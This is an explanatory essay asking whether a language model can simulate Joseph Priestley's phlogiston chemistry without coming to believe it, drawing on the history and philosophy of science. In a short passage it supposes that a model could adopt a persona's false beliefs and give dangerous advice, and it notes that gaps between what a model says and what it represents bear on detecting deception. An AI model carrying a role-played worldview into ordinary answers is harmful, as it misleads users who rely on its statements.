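# Can a language model faithfully simulate an outdated scientific worldview without adopting it?

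## The question, and a chemist who believed in phlogiston

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write in the voice of almost anyone, including people whose beliefs about the natural world turned out to be wrong. Suppose a user asks a model to play Joseph Priestley (1733–1804), an English clergyman and chemist, and explain why a candle goes out in a closed jar. Priestley thought that a burning candle gave off a substance, which he and most chemists of his time called phlogiston, and that the flame died when the air in the jar could take up no more of it. A modern textbook would say that the flame uses up oxygen and dies when too little is left.

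Any chatbot can produce that last sentence. A *faithful simulation* of Priestley must also match the answers he would have given to questions nobody asked him, the points on which he was unsure, and the results that would have surprised him. It has to match his *worldview*, meaning a connected set of claims, concepts, standards of evidence and habits of inference, rather than a list of separate beliefs. The question is whether a model can faithfully simulate an outdated worldview without *adopting* it. A model adopts a worldview if what it treats as true changes and the change persists after it stops playing the part.

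### How to reason with phlogiston

The German chemists Johann Joachim Becher and Georg Ernst Stahl developed the phlogiston theory in the late seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries. Stahl argued that substances as different as wood, wax, charcoal and sulphur all burn because they share an ingredient, phlogiston, which escapes during burning. According to the theory, metals contain it too. Lead heated in the open air turns into a powder that chemists then called a calx and now call a metal oxide. The theory explains this process, calcination, as the metal losing its phlogiston and leaving the calx behind. It explains smelting as the reverse, in which calx heated with charcoal takes up the charcoal's plentiful phlogiston and becomes metal again. The theory therefore treats a metal as a compound of calx and phlogiston, whereas in modern chemistry the metal is the simpler substance and the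 calx is the compound.

In phlogiston theory, air can hold only so much phlogiston, and burning stops when the air is saturated, as the notes to Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*, an annotated collection of early chemistry papers, explain. Priestley (1774), in *Experiments and Observations on Different Kinds of Air*, described air that extinguishes a flame as "so much charged with the phlogistic matter, as to take no more". He thought this because burning candles, breathing animals, rotting meat, fresh white-lead paint and several other things all made a quantity of air shrink and left it unfit to breathe, and the only common feature he could find was that each released phlogiston.

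This is enough for a reader to start answering questions as Priestley would. Why does an animal die in a closed vessel? It breathes out phlogiston until the air can hold no more, and then it dies because it can't get rid of the rest. (Priestley explicitly denied that it died for lack of some nourishing part of the air.) What happens if a sprig of mint grows for a while in air that has put out a candle? The plant removes the phlogiston, so a candle will burn there again. Gunpowder is harder to explain, because Priestley found that it fires in every kind of air. In his theory, nothing can burn without something to receive its phlogiston, so the powder must contain its own receiver, which he concluded was the acid in the nitre, or saltpetre.

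The rules do not yield everything Priestley thought, though. They suggest that a mouse should do badly in air where a candle has just gone out. Priestley expected that too, and was very surprised when the mouse lived nearly as long as in fresh air. He also held his opinions with different degrees of confidence. He considered it an indisputable fact that plants restore spent air, but only a conjecture that they do it by absorbing phlogiston. In a part of the book he labelled as speculation, he suggested that electricity and light were forms of phlogiston and that food nourishes animals because it contains phlogiston. He also wrote that chemists could change their phraseology if phlogiston turned out not to be a substance. A model that had learned only the textbook definition of phlogiston would answer correctly about the candle but probably miss most of the rest.

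### One gas, two explanations

On 1 August 1774 Priestley used a large burning lens to heat the red calx of mercury and collected the gas it gave off. A candle burned in the gas with a remarkably vigorous flame. In his 1775 account, which Le Moyne College reprints, he describes months of wrongly guessing that the gas had something to do with nitre, that it was probably unfit to breathe, or that it was common air. He did not put a mouse in it until March 1775. He expected a mouse to last about a quarter of an hour in that volume of ordinary air, but this one lasted half an hour and survived. He then mixed the gas with "nitrous air" (nitric oxide), his standard test for the quality of air. Better air shrinks more in this test and takes up more nitrous air before it stops shrinking. By that measure the new gas was between four and five times as good as common air.

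As Priestley understood the test, air took up phlogiston from the nitrous air. The new gas could take up much more than common air, so he reasoned that it must have held less to begin with and called it dephlogisticated air. In the same year, he wrote that he no longer doubted that the atmosphere consists of nitrous acid and earth, with some phlogiston added. A simulation of Priestley in 1775 would need to include this idea, which was his own and not part of Stahl's doctrine.

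Priestley had told the French chemist Antoine Lavoisier, among others, about the gas in Paris in October 1774. In September 1777 Lavoisier read a memoir on combustion to the French Academy, also in Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms*. He argued that a burning body combines with "pure air", his name for Priestley's gas, rather than losing phlogiston as Stahl had supposed, and that it gains weight in proportion to the air that disappears. In his account, a calx is metal plus the substance of this air, which he later named oxygen. He complained that Stahl's followers argued in a circle, since they held that bodies burn because they contain the matter of fire and contain the matter of fire because they burn. He called his own account a hypothesis as well, and he was wrong to think that heat and light were a material fluid that escapes from the air during burning.

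Priestley knew all this and took it seriously. In *Experiments Relating to Phlogiston, and the Seeming Conversion of Water into Air* (1783), he summarised Lavoisier's view fairly and admitted that he had been "much inclined to adopt it", until an experiment on lead calx persuaded him otherwise. By the time of *Considerations on the Doctrine of Phlogiston and the Decomposition of Water* (1796), he was living in Pennsylvania, after a mob had sacked his house in Birmingham, and could name hardly anyone outside his old Birmingham circle who still agreed with him. He granted that metals gain something from the air when they turn to calx, but argued that they lose something too. He thought his main difficulty was that nobody could weigh phlogiston, but he answered that nobody had weighed light or heat either. He published *The Doctrine of Phlogiston Established* in 1800 and an enlarged second edition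 in 1803, the year before he died.

The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang argues in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010) that Priestley was not a lone crank. He lists 24 people, Priestley included, who held out for phlogiston, were undecided, or later turned against Lavoisier's system, and he finds it hard to say which theory better fitted the facts known at the time. On this account, a persona that defends phlogiston stupidly is a poor likeness of Priestley. So is one that gives phlogiston negative weight, as textbooks often tell the story, because Priestley declined in 1774 to rely on that idea.

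### How a model comes to speak as Priestley

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until it has a full answer. The *weights* are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that then stay fixed while people use the model. Changing them affects every later conversation. The *context* is the text of the current conversation so far, including any instructions, and a change to it lasts only as long as the changed text stays there. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers that the computer produces when it applies the weights to the context, and it computes them afresh for each new piece of text.

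In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers train a model on an enormous amount of text, most of it recent. Further training then turns it into an assistant that answers questions and already has a character of sorts. A *persona* is whatever character the model speaks as, whether that comes from training or from the conversation. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares several ways of giving a model the persona of a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin. The same methods would work for Priestley.

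The simplest method is a prompt. Sturgeon and colleagues wrote prompts that give the character's identity, era and manner of speaking, and the limits of what he knows. A user can also supply examples instead of instructions. In Sturgeon and colleagues' version, the conversation opens with up to 32 questions and answers about the person's life, written in the first person and without his name. For Priestley, these might mention his experiments on the gas above the vats at a brewery, or the mob of 1791, and the model would have to work out who was speaking. Both methods change the context, and therefore the activations, but not the weights.

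Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a small set of new texts. For each persona, Sturgeon and colleagues used 300 questions with in-character answers written by another language model. Character training adds material about who the character is. In the version they follow, researchers write a short "constitution" that describes the character's voice and worldview, and a second model writes answers that follow it. Training then makes the first model more likely to give those answers and less likely to give the out-of-character ones it would otherwise have given. In the last stage, the model trains on reflective descriptions of itself, written as the character. Fine-tuning on sample answers teaches a model how Priestley talks about air, while character training also has it describe itself as Priestley and state what he values.

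All four methods start from a model trained on modern chemistry. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that this is a basic limitation because such models "cannot forget", and that no prompt, however ingenious, fully removes the hindsight. They prefer to pretrain a new model only on text written before a chosen date, as their group in Zurich has done. For the Priestley of 1775, the training text would not include the word "oxygen", which nobody had coined yet.

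### Two ways to fail

Leakage can run in either direction between the model and the persona. When present knowledge enters the persona, the error is usually called *anachronism*, a term that covers later concepts, attitudes and style as well as later facts. An obvious case is a simulated Priestley of 1774 who mentions oxygen. A less obvious case is one who uses the vocabulary of the period but explains that the candle has "exhausted" the phlogiston in the jar, which is the modern account of oxygen with one noun replaced. A list of forbidden words would miss this error, and it would wrongly reject what the real Priestley wrote in 1796, when he discussed oxygen at length to argue against Lavoisier's followers.

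The model can also take on the persona's beliefs, which is adoption. Testing for it requires a *neutral context*, meaning a conversation with no persona, period or pretence. If a model that once played Priestley says in a neutral context that rusting iron gives something up to the air, it has kept some of the persona's beliefs. After prompting alone, only text still in the conversation could carry a belief forward, so starting a fresh conversation removes it. Fine-tuning and character training change the weights, so the belief can persist in a fresh conversation. A model pretrained only on old books is an unusual case, since it has no modern view of rust to lose.

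Simulating a worldview badly and adopting it are separate failures, and a model can show either one without the other. If a model playing Priestley keeps breaking character to correct him, the simulation is bad, but nothing suggests that the model has adopted his beliefs. Another model might reason flawlessly as Priestley for an hour and then continue to do so when a student asks for help with homework.

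For historians, the main risk is anachronism. Göttlich and colleagues compare the model's position to that of a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot un-know the war that followed. Someone who asks a simulated Priestley how he would have met an objection that nobody raised in his lifetime, and gets a present-day chemist's answer, has learned nothing about 1780. Adoption would also matter to historians if they used the same model to extract or classify information from sources, which is already a common use. Both problems matter to teachers. A lesson on phlogiston is supposed to show how a capable experimenter could hold a false theory for good reasons, and it fails if the persona keeps half-conceding that the theory is false. It would be worse if the students' chemistry tutor, running on the same model, started to agree with the persona.

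The question also matters to people who have no interest in Priestley but need to know how far they can trust what a model says. Sturgeon and colleagues point out that a gap between what a model says and what it internally represents as true affects how much people can infer from its statements, and also matters for methods of detecting deception. They expect this to matter more as people give AI systems more autonomy. Even Priestley's chemistry could lead to dangerous advice. He believed that growing plants restore air spoiled by fire, so a model that had really adopted his view might suggest potted plants to clean the air when asked about running a charcoal grill indoors.

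## Whig history: judging past science by present science

Historians call the most familiar form of anachronism Whig history. The Whigs were the English party that championed Parliament against the Crown, and Whig historians presented their country's past as a steady advance towards modern liberty. In *The Whig Interpretation of History*, the Cambridge historian Herbert Butterfield (1931) extended the label to any study of the past "with direct and perpetual reference to the present". In his preface, he described the typical result as a story that ratifies, if not glorifies, the present.

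The mistake in Whig history begins when a historian compares, say, Martin Luther with today's Protestants and counts him among the people who moved history forward. The historian then chooses facts to fit that judgment. He can find many genuine quotations that, taken out of context, make Luther sound like a forerunner of modern liberty. He finally concludes that history shows steady progress, but he created that pattern himself by choosing what to leave out.

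Butterfield wanted historians to look for the ways the past differed from the present. The early theologians Arius and Athanasius quarrelled over what looks today like a diphthong, and he thought nobody could understand the quarrel without seeing why it was the most urgent matter in the universe to the people in it. But he conceded that a historian never entirely leaves his own age, and that some reference to the present may be inescapable.

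### From politics to chemistry

Historians of science took up the word late. In *Whigs and Stories*, Jardine (2003) says that the first use he could find was at a conference in 1961, and that the word had become commonplace by the mid-1970s. By then the main complaint was about applying modern categories to people who lacked them, as in "Aristotle's biology". Jardine points out that this is not among the faults Butterfield listed. Historians also still made the older complaint, about ranking past scientists by how close they came to modern theory. Such a ranking would credit Priestley with isolating oxygen but fault him for nearly everything he said about it.

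Historians who rank past scientists by present science tend to apply a double standard. They say Lavoisier thought that burning bodies take something from the air because he weighed them, but that Priestley thought they give something off because he was stubborn, getting old, or too attached to Stahl. In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the sociologist David Bloor proposed a symmetry requirement, under which the same types of cause should explain true beliefs and false ones. This does not make the beliefs equally true, and historians can still cite evidence. But a historian who explains Lavoisier's belief by his experiments must also look for the experiments behind Priestley's belief, which fill volumes, and one who explains Priestley's belief by ambition or loyalty must look for those motives in Lavoisier too.

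Quentin Skinner, a historian of political thought, argued in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969) that nobody can correctly say an agent meant or did something if the agent could never have come to accept that description of it. He had in mind scholars who praise past writers for "anticipations". Some of them had debated whether the fourteenth-century writer Marsilius of Padua founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. That doctrine grew out of an argument about the fall of the Roman Republic that began some two centuries after Marsilius died, so he cannot have meant to contribute to it. Blaming people for failures can be mistaken in the same way, because, as Skinner wrote, "failing presupposes trying". In 1774 Priestley was trying to find out what kind of air came off a calx and how good it was, so he did not fail to find a new element.

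The rule allows a description in words the person never used, as long as he could have come to accept it. Priestley might well have accepted a modern account of why he compared his mouse with one in common air. But we know he would not have accepted one that used "oxygen", because he heard the idea explained and rejected it. *Can We Ascribe to Past Thinkers Concepts They Had No Linguistic Means to Express?* (Prudovsky, 1997) examines a harder case, in which the historian Alexandre Koyré credited Galileo with the concept of inertial mass, though neither Galileo nor anyone around him had the language to express it.

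### What historians may borrow from the present

*Presentism* is historians' term for using the present to study the past. A historian can choose questions because they matter now, describe the past in today's words, or judge past ideas by what people now believe. A historian can do any of these without the others, and each has defenders.

The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1990), in *When is Historiography Whiggish?*, defended choosing which past ideas to cover by their present interest. He wrote what he called developmental history, which traces the dominant ideas of a modern science back to their origins, and he saw no reason to give Darwin's opponents as many pages as Darwin. He said that his critics had not produced a single case in which leaving out a blind alley led to a misinterpretation. Phlogiston looks like such a case. Chemistry World quotes Hasok Chang as saying that the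 chemical revolution "as we know it never really happened", contrary to the usual story that Lavoisier converted the chemists almost overnight. Anyone who leaves out Chang's two dozen holdouts and waverers will get the speed of the change wrong, and probably the reasons for it. Mayr's method still seems fine for someone who only wants to know where the idea of oxygen came from.

In *In Defense of Presentism*, the philosopher David Hull (1979) argued that historians should be free to describe past science in present-day language. Histories are written for living readers, and he thought that writing about Greek science in classical Greek would be like using a country as its own map. A historian can use the nearest modern word with a warning or keep the old word and explain it, but both choices need the same explanation, which only someone who knows both vocabularies can give. Hull's example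 is the common claim that Darwin believed in "blending" inheritance. Darwin thought that offspring inherit tiny separate particles, which he called gemmules, and that only the visible traits blend. Hull doubted that anyone could make this clear to a modern reader without the words "genotype" and "phenotype", which Darwin didn't have. He also thought it was wrong to assume that Darwin meant "gene" when he wrote "gemmule". Jardine agrees that a total ban on later knowledge would paralyse historians, who could no longer diagnose a dead person's illness or check most of their sources.

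The defenders concede more about judging past science by present truth. Mayr allowed historians to point out old errors, since scientists criticise their contemporaries all the time. But he thought it unfair to blame Lamarck for believing that animals inherit traits their parents acquired, when nobody seriously challenged the idea until 1883.

Chang's more surprising defence, in "We Have Never Been Whiggish (About Phlogiston)" (2009), separates whiggism from *triumphalism*, which means siding with whoever won. His "Presentist History for Pluralist Science" (2020) illustrates the difference with a plaque on a chapel in Leeds that calls Priestley the discoverer of oxygen. Priestley would have objected that he discovered dephlogisticated air, and Lavoisier would have objected for a different reason. The plaque is Whiggish, but Chang finds it useful because it startles people who give Lavoisier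 all the credit. Judging strictly by modern chemistry would also mean marking Lavoisier down for his fluid of heat, which triumphalists rarely do.

Chang also argues that historians cannot leave the present and should decide openly which parts of it to use. He quotes two replies from the historian Michael Gordin. Gordin says that treating the past on its own terms is "hard, even unnaturally hard", but he does not see this as a reason to stop trying. He also says that Chang's own work ends up Whiggish, because Chang can only judge past science by present science. Chang answers that his present is not the orthodox scientist's, and that he can reject much of the orthodoxy and still think sensibly. That seems right, but he is still replacing one present standard with another. Sympathetic judgments rely on a present standard too. When the science writer Philip Ball calls phlogiston "so nearly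 right", he is being kind to it, but he is still judging it by how close it comes to modern chemistry.

### What this requires of a simulated Priestley

These writers disagree about what a historian may say about Priestley. A simulation has to produce what Priestley himself would say, so most of what they allow a historian to do doesn't apply. For Hull, historians use modern words because they have modern readers, but a persona that does the same is out of character. Any explanation can go in a note beside the answer. The user may ask about whatever interests people today, but the answer should meet three requirements.

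*Own terms* is a slightly stricter version of Skinner's rule. Every sentence should be one that Priestley, at the chosen date, could have accepted as saying what he meant and might have said unprompted.

*Equal footing* comes from Bloor. The persona's confidence, and the kind of reasons he gives, should not depend on whether a claim turned out to be true. A tester could check this with pairs of claims. In 1775 Priestley was sure that plants restore spoiled air, which is right, and that the atmosphere consists of nitrous acid and earth, which is wrong. If the persona states the first claim confidently but is evasive about the second, the model is basing his confidence on modern science.

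*Own problems* comes from Butterfield. The persona's doubts, surprises and digressions should arise from the work in front of him, not from later developments in chemistry. An essay in The New York Review of Books warns against imagining that earlier scientists thought as we do, "only with less information". *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model*, a 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, gives an example. Asked to explain why a Viking would cross the sea in a longboat, in terms that would have made sense to a Viking, AI systems gave answers full of Romantic ideas about sublime nature. The error was in the motives, so checking the answers against a list of facts about Vikings would not have exposed it.

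### Two invented answers

Suppose that a user asks the Priestley of late 1775 why a candle burns so fiercely in the air from mercury calx. A Whiggish persona might answer:

> I can only guess, for we have not yet learned what burning is. I call this air dephlogisticated, though I sometimes wonder whether the flame is really taking something from it. It seems to be the part of common air that keeps us alive. I hold to phlogiston chiefly out of loyalty to Stahl. Forgive me if wiser heads one day see what I have missed.

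A better one might answer:

> This air takes up phlogiston more readily than any other I have met, and a flame can burn only as fast as it gives off its own phlogiston. Common air already holds a good deal of phlogiston, so a candle burns more faintly there and goes out sooner. By the test of nitrous air I find the new air between four and five times as good as common air, and a mouse lived in it for half an hour when I had expected a quarter. I am perplexed about where it comes from, because men make this calx by heating mercury in common air, which ought to load that air with phlogiston, yet the calx gives back an air with hardly any.

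The first answer never mentions oxygen, but every sentence in it is wrong for 1775. "I can only guess" fails the equal footing criterion, since Priestley had measurements from a test he trusted and drew a firm conclusion from them. Wondering whether the flame takes something from the air fails the own problems criterion, because he had no reason of his own to wonder this in 1775. A persona set in 1783 could say it, since Lavoisier's view had tempted him by then. "The part of common air that keeps us alive" fails the own terms criterion, because Priestley thought the new gas was air with unusually little phlogiston, not a nourishing ingredient of common air. Loyalty to Stahl is the kind of cause that Bloor objected to people reserving for false beliefs, and nobody would write a Priestley who believes out of loyalty that plants restore air.

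The persona's apology is the least obvious failure, because Priestley was often modest. But he hedged about specific claims, such as whether phlogiston was a substance, and for specific reasons. The persona makes a general apology to the future, which would seem necessary only to someone who knew that phlogiston theory was later rejected.

The second answer is confident where Priestley had results, and its puzzle comes from his own theory. A modern chemist sees no puzzle there, since the calx gives back the oxygen it took up. But a persona that never hesitated would also fail equal footing, because the real Priestley offered some of his ideas only as conjectures. The persona's doubts should also fit the date being simulated. The worry that nobody has weighed phlogiston, for example, belongs to the Priestley of 1796.

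### Must the simulator suspend its own view?

Butterfield called the Whig interpretation an "unexamined habit of mind", which suggests a much stronger demand than these three requirements. Perhaps a simulator that takes modern chemistry to be true will always let that view bias which doubts and reasons it gives Priestley, and so must suspend the view while it speaks for him. Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, came close to making this demand when he told historians to set aside the science they know and learn the science of their period from its textbooks. But he added "insofar as possible", and said that nobody who managed this completely could write history.

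Hull shows why with an imaginary case. If Darwin had written that snow is black, a historian who had suspended his own view of snow would copy it down. A historian who knew better would ask whether Darwin really believed it, and why. The remark would be strange mainly because Darwin could see the colour of snow as easily as anyone can today. Nobody in 1775 could find out by looking that a candle takes up oxygen, so the modern view of combustion gives no similar reason to suspect that something had gone wrong with Priestley. Hull's case is therefore less awkward for Bloor than it looks, although the second historian does single out a false belief for special explanation.

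Hull also argues that people keep their own views out of their accounts of the past by getting clear about what those views are. Historians called Darwin's theory "blending" because they had confused his ideas with later ones. Similarly, a simulator with a good knowledge of modern chemistry can identify "the part of common air that keeps us alive" as a modern idea in old wording and remove it. Chang objects that a historian who really managed to think like Aristotle would be Aristotle, and would need another historian to explain him. This objection has less force against a simulation, because someone who asks for one wants to hear Aristotle talk and can do the explaining herself.

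Someone can leave present truth out of an explanation while still knowing it. People who demand suspension miss this distinction. A historian can date an old document by calculating the date of an eclipse it mentions, without supposing that its writer knew modern astronomy. A crime novelist who knows who the murderer is can still write a detective who doesn't. The three requirements mean only that Priestley's answers should not vary with what the simulator takes to be true. If chemists announced tomorrow that phlogiston exists after all, his answer for 1775 should not change. A simulator could pass that test while believing in oxygen, though this may be hard in practice.

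A model could write Whig history even if it knew nothing of present-day science. Butterfield saw the Whig attitude in the way Renaissance writers treated the Middle Ages. A model trained only on text from before 1850 would still learn about oxygen from chemistry books, and it could make Priestley just as apologetic about phlogiston as a modern model does.

Reasoning is the hardest case for this distinction. Hull thought that historians must keep their own standards of inference even when they study someone with different ones, because using a principle implies "at least tacit acceptance" of it. A historian can describe Priestley's standards without using them, but a simulator has to use them to answer new questions, for example to infer from the nitrous air test that some new gas contains little phlogiston. If Hull is right, the simulator must therefore accept those standards to some degree.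 But working out what follows from a principle is different from relying on the result. A person who thinks astrology is nonsense can still use an astrologer's tables to work out what he would predict for Tuesday, and then ignore the prediction when she plans her day.

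## Incommensurability: whether old beliefs can be stated in modern terms

Under the own-terms requirement, a simulated Priestley may say only what the real Priestley could have accepted as what he meant. A model that knows modern chemistry might try to meet this requirement by working out each answer in modern terms and then translating it into Priestley's. That would work only if Priestley's sentences had modern equivalents. In 1962 Thomas Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend each argued that some sentences of past science have none.

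They called such theories *incommensurable*, a word from mathematics. The side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. The two lengths can still be compared, since the diagonal is about 1.414 times as long as the side. Kuhn later complained that most readers had taken him to mean that the theories could not be compared at all.

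### The two versions of 1962

Kuhn (1983), in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, recalled that he and Feyerabend had each arrived at the idea of incommensurability after having trouble interpreting scientific texts. He thought he had used the word more broadly and Feyerabend had made the more sweeping claims.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn applied the word "incommensurability" to everything that makes supporters of rival theories talk past each other. They disagree about which problems a theory has to solve, they use the same words differently, and they see different things when they look in the same direction. He wrote that they work in different worlds, which led some critics to accuse him of thinking that theories create reality. Sankey (1993), in *Kuhn's Changing Concept of Incommensurability*, traces how Kuhn gradually narrowed the concept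 to differences in language.

Feyerabend's version was about language from the start. His example in *Explanation, Reduction, and Empiricism* (Feyerabend, 1962) was *impetus*, the inner force that medieval philosophers thought a hand gives a stone when throwing it, and that keeps the stone moving after it leaves the hand. A follower of Newton might equate impetus with momentum (mass times velocity), which has the same numerical measure, but impetus causes the motion, while momentum results from it. He might instead equate it with a force that keeps the stone moving. But in Newton's theory force equals mass times acceleration, so this force is zero for a stone drifting through empty space at constant speed, while the impetus is not. Feyerabend concluded that nobody can define impetus in Newton's terms, because the use of the word depends on the law that all motion needs something to keep it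 going, which Newton's theory contradicts.

Kuhn also thought that a new theory changes the meaning of at least some of the words people use to report observations. If enough of these words changed meaning in chemistry, Priestley and a modern chemist could not even agree that a candle had gone out. Kuhn later said that he had only ever meant "some difference in some meanings of some words". Sankey finds this far from obvious in the 1962 book, but McDowell (2025) argues that Kuhn's thesis was always local. This narrow version is easier to defend and precise enough to apply to single sentences.

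### Sorting the world into different kinds

Kuhn's later version of incommensurability is about *kind terms*, words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet" that sort things into kinds. In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) says that two kinds can share members only if one includes the other. Every spaniel is a dog, for example, but no dog is a cat. If people met an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw their categories rather than just add a word for it.

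Two communities that categorize things differently can't always translate each other's sentences. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the sun and moon as planets but not the earth, and those after him did the reverse. "Planets travel around the sun" therefore does more than contradict the older "planets travel around the earth", because the two sentences are about different sets of bodies. Kuhn also gives an everyday example from French, which has several words for floor coverings but none that matches "mat". A French speaker can truthfully describe any occasion when the cat sat on the mat, but no single French sentence is true on all and only those occasions.

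People learn many scientific kind terms in groups, more through examples and laws than through definitions. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn (1990) points out that students can't learn Newton's "mass" without also learning some of Newton's laws. He calls this sort of structured vocabulary a *lexicon*. A lexicon lets people describe some possible worlds but not others. In 1750, for instance, chemists treated solids, liquids and airs as different chemical kinds, and they counted being liquid as part of being water. They therefore couldn't coherently describe a liquid that turned into vapour and remained the same chemical substance. A modern chemist can pick out what they called water by saying "liquid H₂O", but that phrase doesn't give the meaning "water" had for them.

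For phlogiston chemistry, Kuhn's group of untranslatable terms is small, consisting of "phlogiston", the words built from it, "element" and "principle". A principle was an ingredient that gave a body its characteristic properties, as phlogiston was supposed to make things inflammable and metals metallic. Modern chemists recognise no such ingredients. A reader has to learn these words together. The rest of Priestley's vocabulary, including "candle", "mouse" and "charcoal", needs no translation.

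### Three translations of "dephlogisticated air"

Sankey (1991), in *Translation Failure Between Theories*, argues that pointing at something is never enough to fix what a word means, because the person pointing also needs some idea of what kind of thing it is. This is a problem for translating "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen", its obvious modern equivalent. Priestley and Lavoisier could have used these names for the contents of the same jar, but Lavoisier meant a distinct substance in the form of a gas, while Priestley meant an air, which Sankey explains as a modification of the element air. This doesn't quite fit the Priestley of 1775, who had decided that the atmosphere was a compound, but he did think that the jar held air with unusually little phlogiston in it. He also thought that air could be more or less dephlogisticated, and an air halfway along his scale would be a mixture in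 modern terms. The oxygen in rust is still oxygen, but it is not air of any kind.

A translator could instead use a description, such as "air from which phlogiston has been removed", but would still have to translate "phlogiston". "Whatever escapes from burning bodies" doesn't work, because in Lavoisier's theory a fluid of heat escaped too. Modern chemistry has nothing that fits Sankey's description of phlogiston as something that must be in the body before it burns, and whose escape is the burning itself rather than a side effect.

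A vaguer description, "air with something taken out", has the opposite problem. A modern chemist could agree with it, because air without its nitrogen is mostly oxygen. But Priestley thought the missing substance was phlogiston, which he believed a burning candle adds to the air.

In 1978 the philosopher Philip Kitcher proposed that translators interpret each use of a term like "dephlogisticated air" separately, rather than look for one modern equivalent. When Priestley says that a mouse lived for half an hour in dephlogisticated air, he is talking about the gas in his vessel, so the term refers to oxygen and the sentence is true. But when he defines dephlogisticated air as what remains once phlogiston has gone, the term refers to nothing. The account is attractive because it explains how Priestley could say so many true things about oxygen while holding a false theory.

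Kuhn accepted that modern language can specify what the old terms picked out on various occasions. He denied that this was translation, because a text translated use by use loses what made it coherent. Take a short argument in Priestley's manner:

> Dephlogisticated air holds very little phlogiston. A candle burns until the air around it can take up no more phlogiston, so it will burn longer in dephlogisticated air than in common air.

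In Kitcher's scheme, a translator would probably take the first "dephlogisticated air" to refer to nothing and the last to refer to oxygen, so the argument's conclusion would no longer follow from its premise. Sankey compares this with the English word "bank", which a French translator rightly renders as *rive* for a riverside and *banque* for a lender. English speakers don't infer anything about lenders from facts about rivers, but Priestley drew conclusions about the gas in his vessel from his beliefs about phlogiston, because he thought he was discussing a single substance throughout.

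Kitcher's method still seems useful for working out which of Priestley's statements were true. It is much less useful for simulating him, because it breaks the inferences a simulation needs. Suppose a user asks the persona about an experiment Priestley never made. A model that replaces "dephlogisticated air" with "oxygen" can get an answer only from modern chemistry, and must then translate it into his terms. This leads to errors such as saying that a candle has "exhausted" the phlogiston in a jar, when Priestley believed that a burning candle releases phlogiston into the air.

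### Davidson's objection

Kuhn and Sankey explain all this in modern English, and their readers understand it. The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, thought this undermined the incommensurability thesis. Kuhn, he wrote, is "brilliant at saying what things were like before the revolution", and he says it in the language used after it. Davidson argued that if we can describe another way of thinking this well, we can translate it, and that we could make no sense of a language we couldn't translate at all.

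Davidson's main argument starts from an ordinary conversation. A friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but they differ in where the smaller one stands. The friend may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. The listener has to work out what he believes and what he means at the same time, and she can't begin unless she assumes that he is right about most things. Philosophers call this assumption charity. Davidson concluded that when someone seems to think very differently from us, no evidence can force us to say that his concepts, rather than his beliefs, differ from ours. On this view, Priestley may have had much the same concept of air as we do but been wrong about it.

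Kuhn answered that Davidson, like many philosophers, had confused translating a language with learning it. He agreed that with enough imagination and effort, anyone can learn to understand anything said in another language. But a historian who explains phlogiston keeps the word and shows by examples how chemists used it, rather than replacing it with a modern one. Kuhn said this process "produces bilinguals, not translators", since readers add the old word to their vocabulary.

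This seems a good answer to the charge that describing a theory amounts to translating it. Davidson himself allowed that we can make sense of a local failure of translation, where most of the surrounding language translates well, and by then Kuhn was claiming only that kind of failure. Davidson's point about concepts and beliefs is harder to dismiss, because Kuhn's rule about overlapping kinds helps only after someone has decided that Priestley's "air" and the modern word name different kinds. A critic can always reply that they name the same kind and that Priestley had a false theory of it.

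### The bilingual historian

Kuhn's historian seems to understand a worldview fully without believing it. She can follow Priestley's arguments and say what he would have expected from a new gas, while still thinking that burning candles take up oxygen. Priestley could likewise summarise Lavoisier's chemistry fairly and still reject it.

In Kuhn's view, a bilingual historian must always remember which community she is speaking in and keep the old terms separate from those she uses to describe the world. He compares the old terms to "grue", a word philosophers invented for anything that is green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green, but nobody expects those examined after that date to be blue. A historian can treat "phlogiston" in the same way, though Kuhn admits that the comparison is imperfect because "grue" is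 easy to translate. He says that writers of certain kinds of fiction also use such reserved vocabularies.

If historians can do this, then understanding a worldview does not require believing it. A language model has never handled a burning lens or a mouse, but Kuhn's account gives little reason to think that this keeps it from learning Priestley's terms properly. He held that descriptions of examples can usually replace the examples, and that it would make no difference if a skilled neurosurgeon had implanted the lexicon.

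A particular model may still be a poor bilingual. The historian succeeds because she keeps track of which vocabulary she is using, and a model might lose track. A prompt that sets up the persona also reminds the model which vocabulary to use, but a model fine-tuned on Priestley's answers may get no such reminder in a new conversation. A model trained only on text from before 1775 can't be used to test bilingualism, because it would have only the old vocabulary.

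Kuhn's work also suggests that a simulation could use an old term correctly in ordinary cases and still be unfaithful. He imagines two groups of students learning Newton's term "mass." One group learns it through Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and later meets the law of gravity as a discovery. The other learns it through the law of gravity and later discovers the second law. Both apply the word to the same things, and in ordinary work nobody could tell them apart. But if the moon failed to move as predicted, the first group would feel free to revise the law of gravity, while the other would feel free to revise the second law.

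The same could happen with a model that learned about phlogiston mainly from modern textbooks. It might agree with Priestley about every experiment with candles and mice but disagree with him about a result that is hard to explain with phlogiston. If told that metals gain weight when they turn to calx, it might answer that phlogiston has negative weight, an explanation that appears in the textbooks but that Priestley did not rely on. Routine questions would not reveal the difference, so a tester needs to ask about the difficult results.

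### Sentences that may be neither true nor false

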